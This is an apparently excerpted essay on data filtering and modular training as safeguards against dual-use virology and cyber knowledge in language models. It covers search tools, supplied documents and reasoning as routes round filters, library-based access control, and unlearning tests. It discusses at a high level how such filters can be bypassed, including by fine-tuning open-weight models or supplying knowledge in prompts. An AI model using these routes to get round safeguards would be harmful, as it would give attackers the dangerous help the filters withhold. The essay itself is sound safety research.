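In a footnote to their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. They left this remark out of the passage on retrieval in the 2026 conference version.

There was already some evidence that search doesn't replace the missing knowledge. In Anthropic's planning trial of May 2025, people who had Claude Opus 4 scored far higher than people who had only the internet. But the trial didn't include a filtered model, so it can't show how much of the model's help depended on knowledge in its weights.

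By late 2026, O'Brien had concluded that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information in the prompt. He thought he had based his earlier view too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. As a counterexample, he said that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. By analogy, an attacker who already has the relevant papers could still gain a lot from an agent that can act on them.

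O'Brien's example comes from software, where an agent can run a program and immediately see whether it works. An agent helping someone grow a virus would have to wait for a person to do the experiment and describe the result. The benefit might therefore be much smaller, although the Opus 4 trial suggests it would still be considerable for planning. Cyberattacks are much more similar to O'Brien's example.

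He also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had presented filtering too favourably. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a time, but to stop working as models improve. He thought a robust solution must prevent an open-weight model both from learning dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and that this would require new science, not just scaling up known techniques. His conclusion applies to open-weight models, so it is compatible with his suggestion of a filtered public model and a separate specialists' model on a hosted service.

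### No test with live search

A direct test would give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tool and the same long task. If the filtered model did almost as well, the filter would offer little protection once the model could search. If it did much worse, or needed far more time and help from the user, Wei's forecast would be too pessimistic. As of 2026, no published study appears to have done this. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test comes closest, but it supplied the passage, so the model didn't have to search for it.

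GRAM and similar modular models don't appear to have been tested with supplied documents, search or long reasoning either. Roland and colleagues tried to recover the removed knowledge only by fine-tuning, and measured the result as loss.

The safest assumption is that a GRAM core can use a supplied paper about as well as a filtered model can, since the two had similar losses on the removed subjects. But either could be better. The core in the main dual-use experiment updated on half of the virology batches, so it may have learned enough vocabulary to use a virology paper more easily than a filtered model could. However, the virology module was switched on for all of those batches, so the core might use such a paper less well without it. An open-book test of both models would settle this without another training run.

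### A library in place of a module

A model's ability to use supplied documents is a weakness when anyone can supply them, but developers could also use it to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one filtered model and connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. The vaccine laboratory would get the public model plus a virology library. The firm that defends power stations would get libraries on cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

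This would take only one training run, with no modules, branches or adapters. Four libraries would cover all 16 profiles, and the developer could correct or add a document without retraining. Everyone would use the same weights, which would contain none of the withheld text, so a thief who took only the weights would not get the specialists' version.

The open-book results give some reason to think supplied documents could replace the missing knowledge, but they come from questions that a single abstract could answer. A virologist's question may depend on dozens of papers, or on practical knowledge that no paper states. A model with virology in its weights can draw on all of it at once, while a model with a library has to find the right passages and often reprocess them for new questions. A developer could also combine a library with a module. A library might avoid much of the complexity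 of modular training, but nobody appears to have compared one with GRAM or adapters on the same specialist tasks.

If a hosted public model can search the open web, the developer also has to keep the withheld subjects out of its search results. The classifier that filtered the training data could screen those results, but its false positives would matter more. A training run can lose many harmless articles with little effect, whereas a user would notice one missing from the results.

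### Working out what the model was never taught

People developed today's dangerous technologies without anyone to teach them how, so a sufficiently capable model could in principle derive the same knowledge, even without documents or search. Commenters on O'Brien's and Wei's posts have made this argument. One added that a model would reconstruct dangerous knowledge with the same reasoning ability it uses for legitimate work, so a developer couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at legitimate work.

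How well reasoning can replace missing knowledge should depend on the subject. Much of virology consists of experimental results. Some WMDP-Bio questions, for example, are about which mutations researchers observed in a particular animal experiment. A model that knows general biology could suggest plausible candidates, but it couldn't deduce what happened, and checking its suggestions would take a laboratory. A software flaw is present in the code, so a model with access to the code can look for the flaw by reasoning and test its answer by running the program. This fits the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became much better at writing exploits even without the security data that Moonshot removed. Re-deriving removed knowledge is therefore probably a much greater problem for filters against hacking than for filters against specialised facts about viruses. Planning and troubleshooting a biological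 project fall in between, because they combine such facts with general reasoning.

The available experiments show no sign that filtered models work out the missing knowledge from what they have learned. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models had learned biology but still scored around chance on two medical exams. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in Rathi and Radford's experiments and, up to 5 billion weights, in those of Roland and colleagues. If larger models were better at inferring the missing knowledge, the gap might have been expected to shrink.

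However, the widening gap is in loss, which is measured without letting the model spend thousands of tokens working on a problem. O'Brien and colleagues' cloze scores have the same limitation, because they come from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. These models were also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The results are good evidence that small models don't automatically make up for missing knowledge, but they provide little evidence about a large model trained to reason at length.

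A model can also seem to have derived something that it learned from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was trained on English documents, but some contained short French phrases, and researchers could get basic French out of the model with a suitable prompt. If a filtered model solved a virology problem, the developer would have to search the training data for stray virology passages before crediting the answer to reasoning.

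Research on unlearning has started to address inference directly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticises methods and tests that concentrate on deleting individual facts and ignore how facts support one another. If a developer removes the fact that Anna is Ben's aunt, the model can still infer it from knowing that Anna is Carla's sister and that Carla is Ben's mother. The paper therefore represents a model's knowledge as a network of connected facts, each with a level of confidence. These levels matter because the reliability of an inference depends on the reliability of the facts behind it. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about the first remaining fact and an 80% chance for the second, and the errors are independent, it has a 72% chance of being right about both.

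*REDaCT* (2026) applies a similar standard to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It defines successful unlearning as removing the influence of the forgotten data from both the reasoning and the final answer, so that the model can't reveal the information or reconstruct it indirectly. A model that derives the answer in its reasoning and then refuses to give it would fail.

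Both papers study models made to forget something after training, but the same tests would suit a filtered or modular model. An experimenter could ask for the missing knowledge indirectly, allow the model to reason at length, and grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Comparing results with and without a search tool would separate what the model can derive from what it has to look up.
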